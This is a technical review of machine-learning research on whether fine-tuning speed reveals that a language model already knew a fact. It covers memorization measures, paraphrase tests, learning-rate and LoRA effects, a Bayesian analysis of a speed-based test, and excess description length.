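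The closest test is an older one, *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which used the fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, memorized most new facts within 10 to 20 epochs, while two Gemini 1.5 models never got more than 6% of them right. GPT-4o memorized 91% of a set of facts about fictional people, and the smaller GPT-4o mini memorized all of them, although larger models usually memorize more. But the companies disclose little about their training methods, and the researchers checked accuracy on new facts only after 1, 10, 20 and 30 epochs.

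### Whether the right answer comes before copying

When an answer is long, a model can reach the right result in its own words, so solving a problem can look different from copying its solution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) used this difference in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* to find when a model starts copying each training example. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on worked solutions to problems from two math datasets, GSM8K and MATH.

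In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The training solution calculates 24 for May and adds the two months to get 72. A model that has learned to solve such problems might phrase these steps differently and still get 72, while a model that has only memorized the solution will reproduce its text.

For each problem *x* with training solution *y*, Kang and colleagues tracked two quantities. Acc is the share of sampled solutions that end in the right answer. Perplexity measures how far the model is from reciting the training solution:

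Perp = exp(−(1/*n*) · ln *f*(*y* | *x*))

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the solution and *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole of it. The perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and 1.25 if it gives each token a probability of 0.8. Copying begins when the perplexity falls to a threshold *p*. (A sentence in the paper states this inequality the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.) From that point on, correct answers no longer count:

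MaskedAcc = Acc if Perp > *p*, and 0 otherwise

The pre-memorization accuracy at epoch *m* is the best masked accuracy so far, capped at the model's current accuracy:

PreMemAcc(*m*) = min{ max over epochs 1 to *m* of MaskedAcc, Acc at epoch *m* }

The cap matters only when a model gets worse at a problem it could solve earlier, which Kang and colleagues say is uncommon. The next table shows two problems, using invented numbers and a threshold of 1.3. Each cell gives the share of correct samples, then the perplexity.

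| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Pre-memorization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 40%, 1.9 | 80%, 1.6 | 100%, 1.1 | 80% |
| Problem B | 0%, 2.1 | 10%, 1.7 | 100%, 1.1 | 10% |

The model fit the solutions to problems A and B at epoch 3, so they have the same fitting speed. But it could usually solve problem A before it began reciting the solution, whereas on problem B it went almost directly from wrong answers to reciting.

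Averaged over a training set, pre-memorization accuracy was close to the model's accuracy on new problems. It accounted for 94% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.94) for Llama and 97% for Gemma on GSM8K, and 95% and 88% on MATH. The runs differed in number of epochs, amount of data and learning rate. For each pairing of model and dataset, Kang and colleagues used the single threshold that gave the best prediction, which inflates these figures. However, for Llama on GSM8K, a threshold chosen using one to three runs also worked well on the others.

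Whether a model solves a problem before copying its training answer is more informative than how fast it fits the example, because speed also depends on the learning rate. Kang and colleagues trained models from the same starting model on the same problems with different learning rates, and some reached nearly perfect training accuracy but had very different test accuracies. A high learning rate can make a model copy sooner without making it any better at solving the problem first. Comparing the model's correct answers on each example with its copying of that example partly cancels out the effect of such settings, because they affect both.

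The R² values describe whole training runs, and the evidence on individual examples is less precise. Kang and colleagues tested examples the model had already fitted by starting its solution with a phrase such as "First" or "We know that", which the training solution didn't contain. Accuracy fell much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy, so the model had often learned little beyond the text of those solutions. They also found that collecting more problems like these took half to two thirds as much data as random collection for the same improvement in test accuracy.

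The method is limited as a test for elicitation because a high score doesn't show whether the model could solve problem A before fine-tuning or learned to during epoch 1.

The method also fails for short factual answers, because the model has no different way to reach the right result. If the answer is a single token with probability *q*, the perplexity is 1/*q*, so a threshold of 1.3 counts the fact as memorized once *q* reaches 0.77. A fact the model knew well from the start, with *q* at 0.9, would count as memorized from the first epoch and score zero. For facts, researchers have to change the question to separate content from wording.

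### Asking for the fact in other ways

*FineTuneBench* tested whether models could use new facts as well as repeat them. One set of facts came from news articles of September 2024, after the models' training data ended. The other described people with random names, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, who weighs 126 pounds. After fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues asked the original questions again, reworded versions of them, and questions that required the model to use the facts, such as whether a person weighs over 150 pounds or which of two people is heavier. They compared accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

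| Questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, original wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Fictional people, original wording | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Fictional people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Fictional people, yes-or-no questions | 38% → 45% | 63% → 54% | 57% → 61% |
| Fictional people, comparing two people | 37% → 30% | 35% → 29% | 34% → 39% |

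Accuracy on the original questions shows very little about how well a model handles other questions about the same facts. All three models correctly answered every news question in its original wording, but GPT-4o missed almost half of them when they were reworded. None of the models improved much on questions that required using the facts. When the researchers moved a question's date into the future, the models still gave the memorized answer, although the right response was to decline. Accuracy on modified questions kept improving up to epoch 30 in some cases, well after the models had memorized the originals.

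Rewording may not fully explain the drop on reworded questions. For the news questions, Wu and colleagues also replaced the general instruction before each question and removed the usual formatting. Their one printed example of a "reworded" question about a fictional person matches the training question word for word, yet GPT-4o answers 126 pounds instead of 189. This could be a misprint, or the change in the surrounding prompt could have been enough to make the model answer incorrectly.

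A model might also fail such questions because it can't do the reasoning. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) checked for this by giving models the new statement in the prompt. They invented 75 news items and wrote five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly when they had been fine-tuned on the item itself and no longer saw it in the prompt. These models could therefore do the reasoning but couldn't apply it to what they had learned in training.

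Park and colleagues report accuracy on the consequences of a fact but not on the statement itself, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the gap between reciting a fact and using it. Accuracy after this simple fine-tuning usually fell almost to zero by the end of training, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had probably stopped answering in the required form, in which case the final scores understate what they had learned. Park and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each run for their main comparison.

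Different training data can largely close the gap. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the models, for example, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the right conclusion (the vessel would melt), while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact.

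When the training data repeated the same statement in two formats, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points above strict accuracy, and the models could often state the fact without answering the question. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Varied questions that only asked for the fact, with no worked applications, reduced it from 27.4 to 5.4 points. In contrast, Park and colleagues found paraphrases ineffective in one comparison, and got their best results by training on questions and answers the model had written about each news item. Their paraphrases always restated the news in reply to a general request for information, which may explain why their finding differed.

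A model may contain a fact even when it can't use it. Dai and colleagues trained six models on 1,000 biomedical facts and then asked questions that combined two of them. For example, they trained the models on which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene, then asked which drug targets the gene that the embryo expresses. The models recalled at least 98.6% of the individual facts but answered only 8 to 18% of the combined questions.

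The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the starting item (here, "embryo") from one layer to another and let the model continue. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 32% and 54%. Copying the representation from an unrelated question helped much less. The comparison somewhat favors the starting item's representation, because the researchers could search over every pair of layers for it but only over single layers for the unrelated one.

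A training experiment supports the same explanation without any such search. Dai and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the middle layer's representation of the starting item toward that of a later layer. This raised accuracy on combined questions from about 9% to 17 or 19% in the two Qwen models they tried. In some failures, therefore, the model had stored part of the content as well as the wording, but in a form that its reasoning didn't reach.

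Dai and colleagues also suggest why fast fitting might delay useful learning. Once a model reproduces the training answer, the loss is close to zero, and further training hardly changes the model. Some of their measurements are consistent with this explanation. They tested models on questions that asked which item two facts had in common. With full fine-tuning, the models fitted the facts in about 2 epochs but took 8 to 14 epochs to answer the questions reliably. With LoRA, they took longer to fit the facts, about 6 epochs, but answered reliably sooner, after 7 to 9 epochs.

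### What a paraphrase check can rule out

One natural fix is to count an example as elicited only if the model fits it early and can answer it in new wordings. This would exclude many examples the model had only memorized word for word, but it wouldn't separate old knowledge from new knowledge that the model had learned well. GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the reworded news questions, although it had known none of that news before fine-tuning.

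How much the check helps depends heavily on the model, and it works best for models that learn new facts badly. Suppose that half of the examples a model fits early were known and half were new, and that known examples always pass. If new examples pass as often as GPT-4o mini's did on news questions, 50.5% of the examples that pass were known, barely more than the 50% before the check. The share rises to 64% with GPT-4o's pass rate on the same questions, and to 84% with GPT-4o's pass rate for fictional people.

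A model can answer reworded questions about a fact it has only memorized. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models for longer on repeated statements, accuracy stayed high on questions that asked for the fact in new words but did not consistently improve on questions that required applying or combining facts. Testing inferences as well is therefore stricter. But when the training examples were varied, their models learned invented facts well enough to use them, so passing an inference test doesn't show that a model knew a fact before fine-tuning either.

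These checks can also reject facts the model did know. A model answers MaybeKnown questions correctly with only some prompts, so someone who tests such a fact with two or three new wordings may get a wrong answer and conclude that the model had only stored a string.

A more refined check would measure how soon the model can use a fact after fitting it. If the model already held the fact, it should answer reworded questions about as soon as it fits the training example, whereas a new fact might become usable only later. The delays in *FineTuneBench* and in Dai and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, but neither study measured the delay for facts the models already knew. The delay for new facts can also be short. When Dai and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model with LoRA, it took an average of 6.3 epochs to fit the facts and 6.8 to answer questions about what two of them had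 in common. The answers to these questions were often strings the model had just learned to produce, so an inference test should ask for something that doesn't appear as an answer in the training data.

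## What else makes an example quick or slow to fit?

A model can fit a new fact early without memorizing its wording if the answer is easy to guess or other training examples imply it. It can be slow to fit a fact it already knows if the target answer is long, unusually worded or wrong. Training settings also affect the timing.

### Answers that are easy to guess

Some questions have only a few plausible answers. The table shows how SliCK sorted four types of training question for Gekhman and colleagues.

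| Question | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is X located in? | 56% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| What type of music does X play? | 3% | 45% | 25% | 26% |
| Where is X located? | 7% | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| Where was X born? | 5% | 24% | 19% | 53% |

The model may have learned more about countries than about birthplaces, but guessing could also explain why so few country questions were Unknown. Suppose the model has learned nothing about a place and is equally likely to answer with any of 20 countries, one of which is correct. The chance that 160 independent samples are all wrong is 0.95^160, or about 0.03%, so SliCK would almost certainly classify the fact as known. If the model instead guesses among 5,000 equally likely towns, all 160 samples will be wrong about 97% of the time.

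The model's answers to the music questions look most like guesses. It answered only 3% of these questions correctly with every prompt, but it answered another 71% correctly at least once.

A guessable answer also needs less training. If a model assigns equal probability to 20 countries, a small rise in the probability of the right one makes it the top answer. The model can therefore fit this unknown fact as quickly as a partly known one.

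Gekhman and colleagues drew the same percentage of Unknown examples from every type of question. Easy types couldn't be more common among the known examples, so differences between types don't explain the gap in fitting speed they found. But this precaution doesn't help much with a single example, because some questions are easier to guess than others of the same type.

Names are one reason some examples are quicker to fit than others. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) note that a model may say Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it knows about the author, or because her name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known because GPT-2 XL completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on such shortcuts, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the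 model to have memorized.

Asking the question in several wordings doesn't solve this, because the name sounds Swedish in all of them. A consistent guess could even make a fact HighlyKnown. Saynova and colleagues instead asked the model the same questions about invented people, whose birthplaces it can't know. An evaluator could compare the probability of "Sweden" after Lindgren's name with its average probability after invented Swedish-sounding names. If the two are about equal, quick fitting is no evidence that the model knew anything about Lindgren.

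Models can also produce an answer more readily because it is common. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that a model was more likely to start giving the correct gene code when that code was frequently published, even when they withheld it from training, with a hazard ratio of 3.39 per standard deviation. The model may have learned these codes better before fine-tuning, or it may have produced common codes more readily whatever the question.

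Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about 21,000 questions, each with ten different prompts. Before fine-tuning, its most common answer was "Animalia", which it gave 661 times. After fine-tuning on just ten new facts, it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times. Any question whose answer was Alençon would then look fitted. Researchers can detect this by checking how often the model gives the same wrong answer to different questions.

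### Facts that other examples supply

A model may also work out a new fact from the rest of its training set. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models only on MaybeKnown facts and then reclassified all the facts. With Qwen2 7B, 2,459 of the 71,855 Unknown facts (3.4%) had become MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown. With Llama 3 8B, 5,561 of 67,324 had (8.3%). The researchers suggest that the models inferred these facts from the training examples, sometimes combined with knowledge from pretraining.

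Much of this change could be chance, since the categories depend on random prompts and samples. When Li and colleagues sorted the facts twice without training in between, 5,285 facts moved up to MaybeKnown from the two lowest categories, which they had merged for this test. None moved from those categories to HighlyKnown, whereas 527 of Qwen2's Unknown facts did after training. Those 527 are less than 1% of the Unknown facts, but chance is unlikely to explain their move.

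These facts may not have required any inference. One of the questions was who performed "Rodney Crowell - Greatest Hits", and a model can learn to copy the answer from the question. Li and colleagues also found that 77% of the names in facts that rose from WeaklyKnown to MaybeKnown had a direct link to a name in the training facts. However, they give no comparable figure for facts that didn't rise and didn't check the links for Unknown facts.

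A model can start getting withheld facts right as early as facts it trains on directly. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, the 22 withheld gene codes that the model came to get right took a median of 3 epochs. Disease codes in the training set that the model had latent knowledge of took an average of 2.9. So when a model gets a training question right early, its training on that question may not be the reason.

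To test whether a model needs to train on an example to get it right, researchers can leave the example out of an otherwise identical run. If the model still gets it right at about the same time, the other examples were enough. To find out whether those examples supplied the fact or only elicited knowledge the model already had, researchers can also remove the examples about related names. If the model then fails, it probably derived the fact from the removed examples.

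### Known facts that look new

Sometimes the target answer has the wrong level of detail. When asked where the town of Benedict is, a model that answered "Minnesota" would have been marked wrong because the target answer was Hubbard County. Such ambiguity may partly explain why only 7% of these location questions were HighlyKnown, compared with 56% of those that asked for a country.

The target answer may also be about a different person with the same name. The dataset lists "poet" as the answer to a question about Bruce Smith's occupation, although a football player of that name is much better known. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one listed answer, about 4% of the training data, but that doesn't catch cases where two people share a name.

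A wrong target has a similar effect. Training has to replace an answer the model may have learned well, so the example fits slowly, like an unknown one. A strong competing answer can also delay a correct target. For the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes ranked the national capital, Belmopan, above the correct answer. Recording the model's top answer before training and checking it by hand can distinguish these cases.

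Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about 15% of Pletenev and colleagues' questions, and they counted each refusal as not knowing the answer. After fine-tuning on a single new fact, refusals dropped from 3,189 to 758. But only four facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown, so the model had securely known few of the answers it refused to give.

Pletenev et al. and Li et al. both counted an answer as correct if the target appeared anywhere in the model's response. This avoids penalizing extra words, but it can accept a response that mentions the target without giving it as the answer.

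### A one-token country and an eight-token code

The length of an answer can speed up or slow down fitting, depending on how researchers train the model and what they measure. For example, two answers might both start at a probability of 0.01. One is a country name that is a single token. The other is the code HP:0001251, which a tokenizer might split into eight tokens: HP, a colon, 00, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 1. The model might know the format well enough to be almost certain of the first four.

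The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the earlier tokens. If the last four digits are equally probable and their combined probability starts at 0.01, each digit starts at about 0.316 (0.316⁴ ≈ 0.01).

The two-answer toy model can be applied to each token separately. Raising a token's margin from *m*₀ to *m*₁ takes

((*m*₁ + e^(*m*₁)) − (*m*₀ + e^(*m*₀))) / *k*

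The table gives the time each answer needs, assuming that *k* is the same for every token and that training on one token doesn't affect the others.

| | Country | Code, each token with full weight | Code, loss averaged over its eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding gives the answer | 5.6/*k* | 1.3/*k* | 10.5/*k* |
| Half of all samples match exactly | 5.6/*k* | 7.3/*k* | 58/*k* |

If each token gets full weight, greedy decoding produces the code sooner than the country, because each digit needs only a little training to pass a probability of 0.5 and all four rise at the same time. But when each digit is at 0.5, the whole code has a probability of 0.5⁴, so only one sample in 16 matches exactly. For half the samples to match, each digit has to reach 0.84, and getting there takes longer than learning the country.

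If the training program averages the loss over each answer's tokens, each digit gets only an eighth of the weight, and half goes to the four format tokens, which the model already gets right. The code then takes nearly twice as long to fit as the country, even with greedy decoding.

Two examples with the same starting probability can therefore take very different times to fit, even when *k* and what the model knew are the same. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses a measure that avoids some of these problems. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the new answer and in each of a set of rival answers, and counts the fact as learned once the new answer has the highest total. The rivals need to have a similar length and format, because each extra token can only lower an answer's total.

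### Learning rate, training mix and LoRA

The learning rate affects fitting speed, so a high rate can make new facts look known and a low rate can make known facts look new. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiment with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower and report that their conclusions held, but they show results only for test accuracy, not fitting speed.

They used full fine-tuning, which seems to be less sensitive to the learning rate than LoRA. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites earlier evidence for this difference. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), raising the learning rate to four times its best value lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with LoRA but by only 0.2 with full fine-tuning. That experiment trained models to classify prompts by safety, so it is only indirect evidence about learning facts.

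The learning rate may also change during training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers it. If theirs fell to zero at epoch 20, as such schedules usually do, the 11.4 epochs needed for codes without latent knowledge provided only as much total learning rate as 8.8 epochs at the initial rate. The 2.9 epochs needed for codes with latent knowledge were almost unaffected. On this rough calculation, codes without latent knowledge took about 3.1 times as long as those with it, compared with 3.9 times when counted in epochs. Plotting accuracy against the accumulated learning rate would correct for this.

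The other examples in the training set can slow the learning of new facts. Pletenev and colleagues used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B new facts, either alone or mixed with HighlyKnown facts. The table shows the share of new facts the model had learned after 10 epochs.

| New facts | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
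| 3,000 | 98% | 92% | 48% |

The model saw each new fact equally often in all three conditions, so the slowdown doesn't come from fewer exposures. But adding known facts also made the training set larger, up to 33,000 examples in the last condition. The experiment doesn't show whether the known facts interfered because they were known or because there were so many. Adding the same number of new facts instead would help separate these explanations.

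In a single run with both known and unknown examples, a large share of known examples may slow the fitting of the unknown ones and widen the gap in speed. If researchers train on the new facts alone, the model may fit them so quickly that they look already known. Pletenev and colleagues also found that adding paraphrases of the new questions made learning faster per epoch, but with ten paraphrases, the model saw each fact 11 times as often.

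More recent work suggests that new facts could be slow to fit under LoRA partly because the adapter is nearly full. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on fictional phone books and on false statements about real subjects. They varied the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, from 2 to 1,024. At any given rank, accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, and it fell sooner at lower ranks.

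*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), however, reports that LoRA with a high enough rank matched full training at acquiring new knowledge. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, LoRA took four to five times as many epochs as full fine-tuning to fit new facts, but some of that difference may come from the learning rate. They used the same one for both methods, while developers often choose a higher learning rate for LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, for example, started with a rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning.

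The order of the examples could also matter. At an accuracy check, the model has just trained on the last batch, while later updates may have partly undone what it learned from the first batch. None of these experiments isolated this effect. Shuffling the examples every epoch and averaging each example's fitting time over several runs should remove most of it.

Comparing examples within the same run controls for settings that affect them all equally, but an adapter with little spare capacity or a large share of known facts in the training data may slow new facts more than known ones. A fair comparison requires reference examples that match the tested examples in answer type, length and format, and a repeat run with a different mix of training data.

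### Why invented facts are a poor substitute

Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because training on a false answer about a real subject overwrites old knowledge, and facts about invented subjects are not typical of new facts. The toy model shows how much overwriting could distort fitting speed.

If a model is confident that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, it might give London a probability of only 0.0001, and fitting the false statement that he was born in London would take 10.2/*k*. For someone whose birthplace the model doesn't know, London might start at 0.02 because it is a common birthplace, and fitting would take 4.9/*k*. An experiment that used the false statement about Obama as its example of a new fact would make new facts look about twice as slow to learn as they are.

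An invented subject has no old answer to replace, but the results may depend on how researchers make up its name. Kaplan and colleagues found that invented places interfered more with old facts when their names were realistic.

Back and colleagues used both kinds of invented fact, but they scored the phone numbers by exact match and the false statements by a different measure, so their results don't show which kind a model learns faster.

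Real facts have a drawback too, because a few of the Unknown labels are likely to be wrong. Invented subjects are also better for measuring guesswork, because a correct-looking answer about a person who doesn't exist can't come from knowledge about that person.

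## How well would a test based on fitting speed work?

An evaluator could test whether a model already knew a particular fact by fine-tuning the model on it, along with other facts, and counting it as known if the model fits it early. Many of these positive results would be wrong. If the model knew few of the facts beforehand, most of the ones it fits early will be new to it, even with the fourfold gap in average speed that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues propose, is more robust in some ways, but it applies to whole datasets and can't classify a single fact.

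### Turning speed into a test

Nobody appears to have published a complete test of this kind. The experiments on fitting speed suggest that it would need these steps:

1. Choose one measure of speed before training, such as the first update after which greedy decoding gives the target answer at two checks in a row. The second check screens out answers that the model gets right once and then loses. The fall in loss is a poor choice, because it tends to be largest for unfamiliar answers.
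2. Collect two sets of reference facts, some that the model held before fine-tuning and some that it didn't. Repeated sampling can identify held facts, and events from after the model's training data ended can supply new ones.
3. Match the reference facts to the tested facts in question type, format, answer length and how easy the answer is to guess.
4. Train on the reference and tested facts together, repeat the run with different shuffles, and average each fact's fitting time.
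5. Choose a cut-off using half of the reference facts. On the other half, measure the hit rate (the share of held facts that the model fits before the cut-off) and the false-alarm rate (the share of new facts that it fits before the cut-off).
6. Estimate what share of the tested facts the model held, and combine that share with the two rates to find the probability that it held a fact it fitted early.

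The results depend heavily on which held facts the evaluator picks in step 2. In some settings, models fit HighlyKnown facts within an epoch or two, so a test calibrated on those will seem to detect nearly all held facts. But a test isn't needed for facts that a model states whenever someone asks. Held facts that the model rarely gives when sampled take longer to fit, and those that never appear in samples would probably take longer still. Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests that look accurate in very sick patients but miss mild cases.

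Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many new facts. If the model fits none of 100 new reference facts early, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

### When the model held few of the facts

The calculation in step 6 is Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means early fitting carries no information, and a ratio of 10 means it multiplies the odds by ten.

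The learning curves that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi published imply that their model had latent knowledge of about 7.7% of the disease terms. Their reported counts for the withheld gene terms give a share of 40 out of 378, or 11%.

The next table applies three cut-offs to 1,000 disease terms, including 77 for which the model has latent knowledge. Only the rates for epoch 20 are measurements. The other rates are illustrative because the published results show earlier epochs only as curves, without numerical values.

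| Positive result | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Positives with latent knowledge | Positives without | Share of positives with latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted by epoch 20 (measured) | 98.4% | 69.7% | 1.4 | 76 | 643 | 10.5% |
| Fitted by an early cut-off (illustrative) | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 54 | 138 | 28% |
| Fitted by a stricter cut-off (illustrative) | 40% | 3% | 13.3 | 31 | 28 | 53% |

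Fitting by epoch 20 is almost worthless as evidence of latent knowledge, since it raises the probability only from 7.7% to 10.5%. Nearly three in four positives from the early cut-off are wrong. It catches 70% of the terms with latent knowledge and wrongly flags only 15% of the others, but the others are far more numerous. The stricter cut-off gets slightly more than half of its positives right but misses most of the terms with latent knowledge.

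For 90% of positives to be correct, the test would need a likelihood ratio of 108. With a hit rate of 70%, the false-alarm rate would have to be at most 0.65%. To show that it is that low, an evaluator would need to test about 460 new reference facts and find no early fits.

The same test would do much better on a set of mostly known facts. Of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues sorted, 64% were known. At that share, if the test had a 70% hit rate and a 15% false-alarm rate, about 89% of the facts it labeled as known would actually be known, compared with 28% for the medical codes. Applying an accuracy figure from one set of facts to another therefore requires a new estimate of the share that is known.

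Failure to fit is more informative in this experiment. After epoch 20, the model had not learned 1.6% of the terms with latent knowledge and 30.3% of the others, so an unlearned term had only about a 0.4% chance of being one with latent knowledge. But the 1.6% represents a single term in a group of about 60, and one more slow learner would have doubled the estimate. An evaluator would also have to exclude known facts with wrong or oddly worded targets, because those fit slowly too.

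Some apparent false alarms may be correct detections, because 50 samples can miss a fact that the model knows. The test is meant to find such facts, but a calibration against sampling would count them as errors if the model fitted them early. To avoid this, researchers need facts whose training history they control, as in Zhou's relearning experiment. In that experiment, the advantage from earlier training was too small to identify individual facts reliably.

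Withholding the tested fact might work better than training on it. In the gene-code experiment, latent knowledge multiplied the rate at which withheld terms became correct by 13.67 (95% confidence interval 4.39 to 42.59), compared with 2.72 for disease terms in the training set. If a model begins to answer a withheld fact correctly while training on other facts, that is therefore fairly good evidence that it had latent knowledge of the fact. However, only 22 withheld terms became correct, so the test would have missed at least 18 of the 40 terms with latent knowledge.

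### Earlier methods for single examples

For years, researchers have tracked individual examples through training, mostly to clean datasets or make them smaller. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events in image classifiers. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an example correctly at one point in training and wrongly the next time it comes up. Many examples were never forgotten once learned, and removing a substantial share of these had little effect on test accuracy. Mislabeled examples were among those forgotten most often.

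Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used similar records for language tasks in *Dataset Cartography*. They measured a model's confidence in an example as the average probability it gives the labelled answer over *E* epochs:

confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_E) / *E*

They also measured variability, the standard deviation of those probabilities. Confidence partly depends on how early the model learns an example. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.2 before it learns an example and 0.9 afterwards, an example learned in the second of six epochs has a confidence of 0.78, and one learned in the last has a confidence of 0.32. Examples with low confidence and low variability often turned out to have wrong labels, but others were just difficult.

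Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* that learning times separate rare examples from mislabelled ones poorly, because networks learn both late. They split the training data in two, trained a network on one part, then continued training on the other and recorded when the network forgot each of the original examples. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly, so forgetting times could separate the two groups.

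None of these studies sorted examples by whether the model already knew their content, but they show that slow learning has several causes that learning time alone can't distinguish. The second-split method suggests extending the speed test by training the model on unrelated material after it has fitted all the facts, then checking which facts it forgets first. If it forgets new facts sooner than already known ones that took equally long to fit, forgetting would help separate the two groups where speed could not. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's small test of forgetting is not encouraging, because latent knowledge gave no detectable protection there.

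Other researchers have used fine-tuning to find out whether a particular text was in a model's pretraining data. In *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small number of texts it had not seen, from the same domain as the texts they wanted to test. They then measured how far a score such as perplexity fell on each tested text:

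deviation = score before fine-tuning − score after fine-tuning

Loss fell more on texts that the model had not seen in pretraining, so a test that treated rapid improvement as a sign of familiarity would give the wrong answer here. This doesn't contradict the results on fitting speed, because the loss on an unfamiliar text has further to fall.

The method also differs from the speed test in that it tests whether a model has seen a text, not whether it knows a fact. A model may know a fact without having seen a particular article that states it, or may have seen the article once and retained nothing. Some of the evidence also has another possible explanation. In WikiMIA, one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used, the unseen Wikipedia articles are about more recent events than the seen ones. Fine-tuning on recent articles could help the model with other recent articles just because they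 share dates and topics.

### From single facts to whole datasets

EDL measures something like fitting speed for a whole dataset by comparing the first-pass losses with the finished model's loss on fresh labels. Suppose a model trains on two sets of five labels. In both cases, its loss on the first label is 3.0 nats, and its average loss on fresh labels after training is 0.4 nats. The losses in between are invented.

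| | First-pass losses | Sum | Cost of five fresh labels | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill the model already has | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 nats |
| Skill the model lacks | 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.1, 1.6 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 nats |

A comparison of scores before and after training would show no difference between these datasets. The EDL is over three times as large for the missing skill because the loss falls slowly on the first pass. Further epochs bring the loss down to 0.4.

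Donoway and colleagues use a story about two people to explain why this sum is an amount of information. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends him the answers one at a time, in a code built from the model's current predictions, and after each one they both update their copies in the same way. An answer with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so the first-pass losses add up to the length of her message. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without receiving any parameters. EDL is the part of the message that helps his model predict answers it hasn't seen.

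They expect EDL per example to change differently with dataset size in elicitation and teaching. In elicitation, it should fall from the start, because the first few examples supply most of what the model needs. In teaching, it can rise at first, because the model can't do much with a few pieces of a skill. They use simple models of learning to show what else can raise or lower EDL per example.

If the labels are random, EDL should be about zero. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each label is yes or no. The model's loss is 0.69 nats per label before training, and its loss on new labels is still 0.69 nats afterwards, however many training labels it has memorized. Memorization can make a model fit examples quickly, but it raises EDL only if it helps with new cases. If it makes the model overconfident about new cases, EDL can become negative.

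The result for random labels assumes that the model already expects a yes or a no. If it starts out writing whole sentences, and the first ten labels cost 3 nats each before it learns the format, the dataset has an EDL of about 23 nats even though the labels contain no pattern. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give this effect a term of its own. They show that when a model learns from data, in its prompt or through fine-tuning, its average saving on new questions is

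saving = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations about answers, and decoding loss is how far its prediction falls short of the best one it could make from what it stored. Prior repair is a proposed explanation for why sample questions with random answers in a prompt still help a model, because the samples show it the format, the possible labels and the subject. An evaluator could estimate the prior repair part of EDL by repeating the training run with the labels shuffled.

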